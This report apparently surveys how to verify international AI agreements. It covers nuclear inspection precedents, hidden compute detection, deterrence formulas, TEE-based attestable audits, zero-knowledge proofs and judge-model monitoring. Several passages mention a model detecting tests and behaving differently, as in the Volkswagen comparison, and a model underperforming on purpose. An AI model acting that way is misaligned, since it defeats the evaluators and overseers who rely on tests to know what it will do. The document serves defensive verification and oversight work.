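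*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors monitored a factory from outside. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a few designated exits, with advance notice. The inspectors patrolled the fence, watched the exits and measured outgoing loads, and they could use an X-ray scanner where simple measurements weren't enough. They could not enter the factory to see the production line or workshops, and the arrangement did not let them see any other factory. At Magna, American escorts accompanied the Soviet inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more", as the commander of the American inspection agency put it in a history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

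The equipment took far longer to set up than planned. According to The American Conservative, the inspectors who arrived in July 1988 had little more than clipboards, and the control centre took nearly ten months to install. They gave up on the rail scales, which were too complex to maintain. CargoScan, the X-ray machine for railcars, wasn't ready until early 1990.

CargoScan then caused a crisis in March 1990, when a missile left Votkinsk while the two sides were still arguing over whether the machine was ready (Lifflander 2015). Technical experts agreed on changes that met Soviet concerns without reducing what the treaty documents allowed the machine to do, and by the end of the month the machine was scanning railcars. A standing commission in Geneva already existed to negotiate equipment and procedures. An AI agreement would probably need a similar commission, because its instruments will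 also have faults that look like bad faith.

Portal monitoring under the treaty ended on 31 May 2001, after almost 13 years. Baker notes that New START left it out, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

### What AI verification can borrow

Baker, who later led the 2025 study that divided AI verification into four subgoals, found that the strongest widely used nuclear verification system for each of three kinds of treaty had no known major failures and had caught the few known attempts at serious violations. That record is encouraging, though it can't include violations that nobody discovered. Weaker systems did fail. In Iraq, the inspectors' job was to check declared sites, and the country came close to building nuclear weapons in buildings next to the ones they were visiting. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, many states gave the IAEA wider powers to look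 for secret ones.

Baker is therefore cautiously optimistic about an AI agreement that would limit training that uses thousands of specialised chips and check compliance through mechanisms in those chips. Baker argues that the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones nuclear negotiators overcame, if engineers develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and governments set up a limited verification system early and make it easy to expand. Governments took this approach to nuclear weapons when they accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

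*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that new ways to verify missiles helped make the INF Treaty possible by widening the range of deals politicians could consider. The report judges that rules on what data centres compute are largely unverifiable today but could become verifiable within a few years of serious work. In one of its schemes, a data centre that both sides have verified would run checks on secret material and release only agreed results. Like the sealed room for recomputation, this would be an information barrier on a much larger scale, and it would face the same problem of trust in electronics.

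One advantage of software over human inspectors, as Lawfare points out, is that engineers can design it to keep only the result, whereas people remember what they see inside a weapons site.

Shih and colleagues' November 2026 paper on verification between the United States and China also draws on past cooperation and discusses how to develop methods that both countries trust. Yan and Glaser had similarly proposed, for warheads, that laboratories from several countries agree on a common test object, a minimum set of attributes and an information barrier that everyone could check. A sensible first project for AI would be a common test model that both countries could use to compare their instruments.

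### Where the comparison breaks

Baker finds no obvious nuclear counterpart to verifying software or how people use it, and doesn't claim that template and attribute measurements carry over to AI models.

Unlike a warhead, M can be in any number of places at once, and each copy costs almost nothing, whereas building another warhead takes kilograms of rare material. Dismantling a warhead in front of inspectors leaves State A with one fewer, but it may lose nothing by deleting M in front of them. The guards at Votkinsk could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, but a two-terabyte model fits on a pocket-sized drive. Ansari cites a study suggesting that frontier models' size may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect than it is for smaller files, but only if someone is monitoring network traffic. Enriching uranium also scatters particles that inspectors can collect with a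 cloth, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

Models also change much faster than nuclear material. The IAEA schedules inspections to detect missing material before a state could turn it into a weapon, typically every one, three or twelve months. State A could load an adapter or rewrite a system prompt in minutes. An inspection of M in the morning is poor evidence of what State A serves in the afternoon, so an agreement would need continuous records, such as those from network taps.

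The attribute approach has a further problem when applied to AI, because nobody knows of a property that every dangerous model must have and that an instrument could measure. Nuclear inspectors know what to look for because a nuclear weapon has to contain plutonium or highly enriched uranium. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts nuclear measurements, which trained experts can check independently against objective standards, with methods for examining the inside of a model, which don't yet give evidence that all AI experts would accept.

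Finally, plutonium emits the same radiation whether or not an inspector is present, so repeating a measurement makes the reading more reliable. An AI model may detect a test and behave differently during it, so repeating the test may only reproduce the same misleading result.

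## How could a party pass both checks and still break the agreement?

State A can pass an identity check and a behaviour check on the same day and still break the agreement. The checks cover only one model, in one place, and the behaviour the examiners tested, so a violation can involve another model, another place or untested behaviour. The table assumes that State A has promised to serve only M, use it only for agreed purposes and declare all its large-scale computing.

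| Gap | What still passes | Broken promise | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A serves a different model after the test | The examiners' report on M and the hash of the stored file | The service runs M | Recomputing a random sample of real answers |
| M's weights stay the same, but a filter, prompt, adapter or tool changes | The hash of the weights | The service behaves as the tested system did | Comparing the running system with the whole manifest |
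| State A uses M for a purpose the examiners didn't test | All identity checks and all tests | M serves only agreed purposes | Sorting sampled records by purpose, and interviewing staff |
| M behaves differently outside the test | All identity checks and all tests | M is harmless in use | Screening a random sample of real answers |
| An undeclared model runs beside M on the same cluster | Tests of M, and recomputation of declared answers | The cluster runs only M | Accounting for all the computing in the cluster and everything that leaves it |
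| An undeclared cluster runs elsewhere | Every check at the declared sites | State A has declared all its computing | Chip records, power data, informants and inspections |

A party can substitute another model undetected only if the check happens just once, and can leave out a filter undetected only if the check covers just the weights. Inspectors can detect the substitution with continuous records and the missing filter with a full manifest.

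When a party uses a tested model for a new purpose, the problem is mainly in how the agreement is drafted. Suppose the examiners tested whether M helps the public with pathogens, and State A then sets 50,000 copies of M to work on AI research. M hasn't changed and the test result is still correct, but the test didn't cover AI research. The agreement can list the permitted uses and require a new test before State A adds another use.

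The other three gaps are more serious because they can remain even when the declared service matches the manifest exactly and the examiners do their work well.

### Different behaviour outside the test

The car industry has a well-documented precedent. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* explains that the software could recognise the tests because regulators used standard, published driving cycles.

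An identity check would have found nothing wrong, since the cars in the laboratory ran the same software as the cars on the road. If the laboratory test had been repeated, the cars would have passed again. Researchers at West Virginia University revealed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road and publishing the results in March 2014. The EPA issued its first notice of violation in September 2015 and announced a week later that it would screen for such software. One of the settlements required Volkswagen to test its cars in use, with the same type of portable equipment the researchers had used.

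Screening a random sample of M's real answers is the equivalent of a road test, but the comparison is imperfect in two ways. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately made their cars behave differently under test, whereas a model may do so without anyone at the developer planning it. And a few drives were enough to detect the excess pollution because a diesel engine pollutes whenever it runs, while M might give a forbidden answer only once in a million conversations.

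According to the Department of Justice, Volkswagen told regulators that one software update would improve durability and emissions, when its real purpose was to switch off the emissions controls sooner outside a test. An agreement therefore shouldn't let State A decide which of its own changes count as minor repairs.

### An undeclared model on a declared cluster

Recomputing M's declared answers can't reveal a second model, because State A never declares the second model's answers. To detect one, State B has to account for all the computing done on the cluster. Baker and colleagues propose estimating how much computing the chips did from measurements such as power use, then comparing the total with what the declared work should have needed.

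Suppose the sensors indicate that a cluster did as much work as 18,000 chips do in a month, and the declared work accounts for only 16,900 of them. The other 1,100 are about 6% of the total. State B has good reason to investigate if the comparison is accurate to within 2%, but if it is accurate only to within 10%, State B can't tell a second model from a measurement error. The same percentage error could conceal more chips in a larger cluster, since 10% of 200,000 is 20,000. Baker and colleagues list predicting a given job's power use among the research problems that still need significant progress.

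Changes in power use over time may help reveal a violation even when the total matches what was declared. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) cites work by Kimpson, Baker and Graham showing that readings from a facility's meter can distinguish training from inference. Signs of training would be suspicious in a cluster that State A had declared for inference only.

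The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues designed offer a separate check on anything the second model sends out. They would reveal little about a model whose results were not sent out, so State B also needs the power accounting.

Baker and colleagues suggest setting separate limits for violations at declared and hidden sites, each at half the amount that worries the negotiators, so that small violations at both don't add up to a large one.

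### Undeclared clusters

Hidden clusters are the most serious gap, because checks at declared sites can work perfectly and still miss them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: controlling chips in monitored facilities, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that were never declared. They conclude that finding undeclared chips is the first task to fail as a violation requires less computing.

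A facility's computing capacity can be measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. In one study, software analysing satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. A facility of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

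Koopmanschap and Barten consider facilities mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if they aren't deliberately concealed. They can't rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

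Chip records give a rough upper limit on how many chips a party could be hiding. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That is far more than enough for a frontier training run, but there is no evidence that one owner has them all.

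A developer might also divide a training run among many small sites. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that this will soon reduce efficiency only slightly, so verification would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a very low limit partly for this reason. Its draft treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would forbid keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

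Parshall is more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten about finding sites that small. A group of 16 H100s uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households, while most businesses use far less at night. In one sample of buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had such a steady load. A 16-chip site with its own electricity meter would therefore stand out.

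Electricity companies have found hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

A site that shares a larger business's power supply doesn't stand out in this way, so inspectors would have to visit. Parshall estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 sites of 16 chips, and that about 235,000 American businesses use enough power to conceal one. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. The US workplace safety agency already carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. For a run a tenth as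 large, they would need about 24,000 inspections a year, because there are only 13 sites to find.

These estimates assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips, and that nobody has falsified the electricity data. A government checking its own companies can rely on the data, but State B can't if State A's government is cheating and has influence over its electricity companies. Between rivals, Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate is safer to plan around, unless State B's inspectors can read the meters themselves.

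Alternatives to physical searches include customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. These are among the ten methods that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines. Each can fail, but one may catch what another misses. The paper cites an American programme that rewards people who report financial crimes. Three informants exposed the misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch, which led to a settlement of $415 million and awards of $83 million.

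Informants are more likely to expose a large hidden network than a small one. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes a network that would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each, and reasonably argues that everyone involved would be unlikely to stay silent. Parshall's 130 sites might need only one or two full-time technicians, though electricians and building staff might also notice unusual equipment.

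### Why the weakest check sets the odds

Suppose State B would detect a false claim about which model is running 95% of the time, a false claim about how it behaves 90% of the time, and hidden computing 40% of the time. These figures are invented, but the ranking is plausible. By Baker and colleagues' weakest-link argument, State A would cheat by hiding a computing cluster, so the regime's overall detection rate would be about 40%.

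State B should therefore spend additional money first on finding hidden computing. If it had four independent methods, each with a 40% chance of finding it, at least one would succeed 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴). That is still below the 90% for the behaviour tests, so hidden computing would remain the weakest part. A fifth method would raise the figure to 92%, and a cheater would then have a better chance of evading the behaviour tests.

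The argument assumes that State A cares only about avoiding detection. Baker and colleagues note that State A may accept a greater risk of detection if the safer route requires far more resources. Building a secret cluster takes money, chips and time, while removing a filter takes almost none of these. A company in a hurry might remove the filter even though State B is more likely to notice.

The lowest figure, the one for hidden clusters, matters most and is also the least reliable. State B can measure how well recomputation works by running trials with known substitutions. It has no comparable way to measure how well it finds hidden clusters, because it doesn't know how many it has missed.

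### When the risk of detection is enough

State B doesn't need to catch every violation if State A has to cheat in secret and expects a heavy penalty when it fails. The simplest condition for deterrence is:

chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose cheating is worth 15 units to State A and the penalty for getting caught is 30. With a 40% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 12, which is less than 15, so State A cheats. State B could deter cheating by raising the chance of detection above 50% or the penalty above 37.5.

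This version assumes that State A keeps its gain even after State B catches it. Parshall uses a different condition, from a textbook by Avenhaus and Canty, in which detection also takes the gain away:

chance of detection > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

The same figures now give 15 ÷ 45, or 33%, so a 40% chance is enough. Which formula applies depends on the violation. Inspectors can confiscate a hidden cluster, but nobody can be sure that State A has deleted every copy of a model trained there. For forbidden training, negotiators should therefore use the stricter first formula.

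Deterrence can also fail. At a 33% chance of detection, a state that broke the agreement anyway would go undetected two times in three. The condition works only if State A makes the same calculation as State B, using similar estimates of the odds and the gain.

Under both formulas, deterrence is much harder if one success would be decisive. Suppose a secret project could bring State A a lasting military advantage worth 1,000, while the penalty is still 30. Under the first formula, even certain detection wouldn't deter State A. Under the second, State B would need a 97% chance of detecting the project, and it would have to act before State A finished. A state that had already won such an advantage might not face any penalty.

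The speed of detection then matters as much as its probability. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that agreements that verify compliance but don't enforce it through the chips would become unstable if governments believed a short violation could be decisive. But if State B learned of a violation almost immediately, State A would have perhaps a few hours to complete the decisive step.

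The time available may also shrink during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years of the pause, the follower would need only 5.7 months if computing power kept doubling every six months.

In Gan's example, cooperation remains worthwhile for 18.9 months, after which adequate monitoring would cost more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. These figures depend on assumed values for what each country stands to gain or lose, so they aren't forecasts. The more convincing point is that if chips keep accumulating during a pause, monitoring that was adequate in the first year may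 not be adequate in the third.

No formula can determine how much risk a government should accept. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the two sides in the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests proposed numbers of inspections that reflected political judgements about tolerable uncertainty, not technical findings. They couldn't agree, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive checks. For random searches, at least, Parshall finds that raising the target level of assurance from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.4 times as many inspections.

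### When nobody has cheated

Honest operators can set off alarms too. An engineer may install an update before the new manifest goes out, a chip may fail, or rounding noise may push a correct answer over the threshold. If State B treats every mismatch as a breach, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement, but if it accepts every excuse, State A can pass off real violations as faults.

Plausible excuses weaken deterrence. Suppose State B's checks flag 90% of violations, but State A can plausibly blame a malfunction for half of those. Then only 45% of violations lead to a penalty, and State A will use that figure when it weighs the risk. Such excuses can last a long time. The Department of Justice alleged that Volkswagen employees gave regulators innocent technical explanations for more than 18 months after the road tests.

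The best protection is to agree on a normal rate of faults before the agreement starts, based on trials with honest operators. Suppose the trials produce three alarms a day, and cheating would add one more. Four alarms in one day would not be unusual. Over 30 days, though, honest operation should produce about 90 alarms and cheating about 120, and honest operation would produce 120 or more by chance well under 1% of the time. State A could explain away each alarm separately, but not the total. This works only if the faults are independent, because one bad software update could cause hundreds of alarms at once. State A should explain any such cluster, and State B can check the explanation by repeating the work with the old software.

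### From clarification to intrusive inspection

Even a suspicious total doesn't show what happened. Baker and colleagues propose a series of responses, each more costly and confrontational than the one before:

1. **Ask for clarification.** A standing commission of technical experts from both states handles misunderstandings and small faults.
2. **Investigate the suspicious area.** State B samples more of the outputs, chips or staff involved. This costs State A time and money, which gives it a reason to keep good records.
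3. **Use more intrusive checks.** The sealed room might release more than a pass or fail, or more people might examine State A's declarations. In the last resort, State B's inspectors would read the code themselves, at the cost of its secrecy.
4. **Demand a temporary pause.** State A switches off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This rules out a continuing violation on those machines but could be very expensive.
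5. **Apply part of a penalty.** This discourages State A from committing a series of small violations, each too ambiguous to prove.

State A might refuse to cooperate. The agreement can make refusal itself a breach, so State B doesn't have to prove what State A was hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a similar rule in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, under which chips must stay switched off if nobody can verify their use, and inspectors check that they do.

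State B also has to work out who was responsible. A company might have broken the rules without its government knowing, or a customer might have misused a cloud provider's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. If a government promptly reports a company, it is probably not the company's accomplice, but State B would have reason to suspect a government that stayed silent.

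Political pressure can stop an inspection before it begins. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, observes that states have historically not demanded special inspections when a great power protected the suspected violator. It proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Automatic triggers matter even more if the suspect is itself a great power, as either party to a US–China agreement would be. Without a reliable estimate of the normal fault rate, however, they will cause needless inspections.

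Each step also needs a deadline. Volkswagen spent 18 months giving explanations, longer than the 12 months the follower in Gan's example needs to catch up. If State B may have only six months to respond, the parties can't spend most of that time exchanging letters. Requests for clarification should be answered within days, and a pause should begin automatically if a serious question is still open after a few weeks.

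## How can an evaluation result be tied to the model in use?

When an AI company publishes safety results for a model, outsiders usually can't confirm that customers are getting the model it tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave customers a way to match an answer to the evaluation of the model that produced it. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and nothing in the report links the two. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

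To tie a result to a service, the examiners first sign a single record containing the result and the hashes of the model, the test code and the test questions. Then someone checks that the service runs a model with the same hash. If any of the hashes were missing from the record, State A could attach a good result to another model, an easier set of questions or more lenient marking.

Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall treat this as proof that the other companies could do the same. But a customer has to trust Replicate to run the version with that hash, and State B could not trust State A in this way.

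### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that covers both steps. All the sensitive work happens inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). Each TEE starts from published software, creates a fresh pair of keys and signs a report of its software and its public key. The developer and the auditor check this report before they send anything, then encrypt their files so that only that TEE can read them. The system has three stages:

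1. **Prepare.** This stage is optional. The developer uploads the model, and the TEE makes a smaller version by rounding the weights. It hashes both versions and signs the pair of hashes.
2. **Audit.** The developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test code and questions. A new TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the uploaded code from interfering with the rest of the system, and releases one overall result.
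3. **Serve.** A third TEE fetches the earlier records and includes them in its own opening report. The developer loads the model. The TEE hashes it and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the records.

The signed records go into a transparency log, a public list from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

| Stage | What the TEE signs | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Hashes of the full and the smaller model | The smaller model came from the full one by rounding |
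| Audit | Hashes of the tested model and the test, with the result | This model got this result on this test |
| Serve, at the start | The TEE's public key and the earlier records | The service accepts only the model in those records |
| Serve, for each answer | Hash of the model, the question, the answer and the audit result | The audited model wrote this answer |

Before sending a question, a user's software compares the TEE's report with the published software and checks the chipmaker's signature. It also looks up the audit record in the log. When the answer arrives, it checks that the answer's signature covers the user's question, the answer and the model hash from that record. The user can keep the signed answer and show it to a regulator if it reveals something the audit missed.

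Schnabl and colleagues describe an audit signature that covers the result, but the signature in their step-by-step listing covers only the hashes of the model and the test, and the result is published separately. Engineers who followed the listing would leave the result, the most important entry, unprotected. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) demonstrates a fix on a synthetic record, in which the chip signs the hash of the result together with a fresh random number from the checker. Nobody could then swap in another result and keep a valid signature. The random number also prevents the reuse of old reports, a protection that Schnabl and colleagues leave out of their listings.

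The prepare stage lets a developer serve the full model based on tests of the smaller one. That is risky if an agreement limits a dangerous skill. On a general-knowledge test, the smaller model scored 51.4% and the full-precision model 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. Even with a genuine signed link between the two hashes, the result would understate what the served model can do. State B should insist that the examiners test the version State A will serve.

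### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU ("enclave" is another word for a TEE). They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with its weights rounded to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising news articles and responding to toxic messages.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
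|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary machine, four CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, full-precision model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 in the paper's abstract compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU. The enclave cost only 2.2 times as much as the ordinary CPU, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. A test with 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 75 hours and cost $29 in the enclave, compared with 41 minutes and 60 cents on the GPU.

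Protected GPUs remove most of that difference. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a protected H100 on Google Cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, supplied secret prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set on harmful content in a local context. The test was a large advance on OpenMined's earlier trial with GPT-2.

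Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5%, a figure they took from a 2023 Nvidia article. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured it on the same type of Google Cloud machine in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. At a fixed rate of requests, ordinary mode processed 17.7% more tokens than protected mode with one model and 21.1% more with another. They had switched off Secure Boot, so their set-up wasn't fully secured. Asad and Grunseid found that the newer B200 chips lose only 1–3% when well configured. At any of these rates, overhead is no longer a serious objection to running evaluations this way.

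The Google trial covered only the audit stage. It kept each side's files secret from the other, but it did not connect the result to the model that Google's customers use. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI had to trust the company whose model it was testing.

Rival states would not accept that last arrangement. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also make a leak easier, because breaking any one of the TEEs would expose both the model and the questions. State A and State B could instead run the test in the sealed room they use for recomputation, where each state's own computer would check the hashes and sign the record.

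### Proving a score mathematically

With a zero-knowledge proof, State B would not need to trust a chip's signature. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes attaching a proof to each test answer to show that a model with a given weight hash produced it. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score without seeing the weights. A user who later doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that a model with the same hash produced it.

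The provider can "predict, then prove", answering at once and supplying the proof minutes later. A successful challenge covers only the answer in question, but challenging answers at random gives the same statistical assurance as recomputing randomly chosen ones.

South and colleagues demonstrated the method only on small models, but newer systems make it affordable for much larger ones. *Sable* proves a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. Proving 500 such requests would take about 13 hours on one GPU and cost $32. But its proofs gradually reveal information about the weights, enough to expose a secret model after about 20,000 proofs, so State A couldn't use it for M.

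Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. By default, it proves only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. That would be enough for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter. For longer answers, it offers a looser check on every token, but a provider can cut off a dangerous ending and still produce a valid proof of the shorter answer. *Sable* also proves that the model stopped where it should have.

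State A has to compute the proofs itself, so it has to see the questions and could train the next version of M on them. A TEE or a sealed room can hide the questions from State A, so both are better suited to secret tests. If a second model marks the answers, someone also has to prove that model's calculations. A score for a whole-number version of M applies directly only to a service that runs that version.

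Mathematical proofs have an advantage when many countries need to check a result, because, as *zkLLMPoT* points out, others can verify such a proof without matching the developer's computing power. A small state that joined the agreement could check M's score on a public test without sending inspectors or owning AI chips.

### Testing the answers that users receive

To check that M behaves in service as it did in the test, State B can use the traffic sample it already takes for recomputation. The computers in the sealed room first recompute a sampled answer to establish whether M generated it, and can then run a compliance test on the same conversation. In this test, a judge model, an AI model that grades another model's answers, checks whether the answer gave forbidden help.

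Each sampled conversation then has one of four outcomes:

| | The answer is harmless | The answer gives forbidden help |
|---|---|---|
| **The rerun matches M** | State A is keeping its promise in this case | M is not harmless, and the examiners missed something |
| **The rerun doesn't match M** | Another model or setting is in use | Another model or setting is in use, and it is dangerous |

State B's response would depend on whether the answer came from M. If M gave the forbidden help, State A may have acted in good faith, and the examiners need a better test. If something else did, State A has to explain what was running.

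Scher and Thiergart write that monitoring every copy of a deployed model is critical to many policy goals, but difficult because the monitors have to know about all of the model's use. They suggest securing the weights so that the weights can't leave the data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. The taps and the sealed room would provide much of that monitoring.

The judge will make mistakes. Suppose State B samples 10,000 conversations a day and one answer in 1,000 gives forbidden help. If the judge catches 90% of those answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, it flags 9 real violations and about 50 harmless answers a day. As with equipment faults, the monthly total is more informative than any single flag. The judge would flag about 1,770 answers a month, compared with 1,500 for a service that never gives forbidden help.

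But if the judge actually flags 0.6% of harmless answers, a compliant service would produce 1,800 flags. A small error in the assumed false-alarm rate could therefore hide the violations or make a compliant service appear to break the rules. That rate may also change if users start asking about different things. It would be safer for examiners whom both states accept to read the flagged conversations inside the sealed room. There would be about 59 a day, which a small team could read.

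| Method | When it tests M | Does State A see the test questions? | What State B has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit in a TEE | Before release | No | The chipmaker, and the security of the site |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Before release, or when challenged | Yes | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Compliance test on sampled traffic | During use | There are none; users supply the questions | The taps, the sealed room and the judge |

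Sampling can't replace the audit, because it detects forbidden help only after somebody has received it and covers only the requests users happen to make. An agreement should therefore require both an audit before release and compliance tests during use.

### A secure record of a poor test

Binding a result to a model protects the result from tampering but doesn't make the test any better. A TEE could have signed any of the following scores on Schnabl and colleagues' general-knowledge benchmark, which show how much the choice of test matters. The 4-bit model scored 51.4% when answers in the wrong format counted as errors and 57.4% when those answers were left out. Llama's published score, from prompts that included five worked examples, was 66.7%.

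If the agreement set a ceiling on M's score, State A would prefer whichever method gave the lowest score, so the parties have to settle the scoring rule before the test. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system that does this for judging grant applications. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a public list of hashes covering the model, the marking scheme, the prompt template and the software, so it can't quietly change the standard afterwards. State A and State B could do the same with the pass mark and the permitted number of attempts.

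A developer can also run a test many times and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found one leading company had tested 27 private versions of its model on a public ranking site and then published the top scorer. Each result was genuine, but the selection made the published one misleading. An agreement could require the examiners to register every run in the log before it starts. State B would then know that a run took place even if nobody published its result.

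A signature could do harm if officials took it as evidence that the test was good. The signed record would be authentic even if the examiners made too little effort to bring out M's abilities or M underperformed on purpose, so State B's experts would still have to judge the test itself.

### How long a result should last

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems and people keep finding new uses for them. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind every finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. Auditors would examine governance and other things that change slowly at regular intervals, review major changes and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for the parts that change quickly.

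M's record should have an expiry date, perhaps six months after the test. It should expire earlier if the test questions leak, researchers find a flaw in the equipment that signed the record, or elicitation techniques improve.

Changes to M need their own rules. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, with thresholds that they offer only as illustrations:

- A large shift in capability or refusals on a fixed set of tests, or a new dangerous capability, requires a full re-evaluation.
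- A measurable drift in the model's ordinary answers requires the company to update its documentation.
- A change to a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or a tool, requires a logged notice within a fixed time.

The third rule is too weak for an agreement. The examiners should repeat the safeguard test before State A removes a filter, and a notice alone doesn't ensure that. The first rule is hard to apply, because nobody knows that a capability has shifted until someone measures it. Each change outside an agreed range should therefore lead to a short test, and a large difference in the score should lead to a full one. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that companies may tune their models to a fixed set of tests, so the examiners should rotate the questions.

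### Keeping the questions secret

A test stays useful for longer if its questions are kept secret. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark questions. For their own trial, they used AILuminate prompts that no model had processed.

State A will worry that secret test code could leak M's weights, and State B will worry that secret serving code could copy the questions. In Trask and colleagues' design, each side may hide parts of its code from the other. Software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Google couldn't fully meet this condition because rewriting its software to use only open functions would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but State B should not accept the same shortfall.

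Secrecy also makes it hard for State A to object to unfair questions. State B could publish a salted hash of the questions before the test and reveal the questions after retiring them. State A's experts could then confirm that these were the questions in the record and check whether they were reasonable. The most dangerous questions would have to stay with a small group that both states trust.

### When the judge model retires

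Many evaluations use a judge model to mark open-ended answers, and that model may belong to a company that later withdraws it. In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, Ku and Siddiqui (2026) examined 22 retirements of commercial models by three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months, whereas an arms-control agreement might need to last for decades.

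A replacement model may make quite different decisions. Groq, a company that hosts open models, recommends GPT-OSS 120B as a replacement for Llama 3.3 70B. Ku and Siddiqui compared the two models' decisions on the same 50 cases. GPT-OSS reversed 19 of Llama's decisions (38%), and approvals fell from 23 to 6. Random variation doesn't explain this, since repeated runs of the same model rarely changed its decision. But Ku and Siddiqui used data collected for another purpose, and the two models ran with different settings, which may account for part of the difference.

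If something similar happened under an agreement, M could pass in January and fail in July without having changed. Ku and Siddiqui propose keeping a package of evidence with each decision, including the evaluator's exact version and settings, the raw responses and a note of whether the evaluator is still available. Under their proposal, nobody may replace the evaluator with another model without disclosing it.

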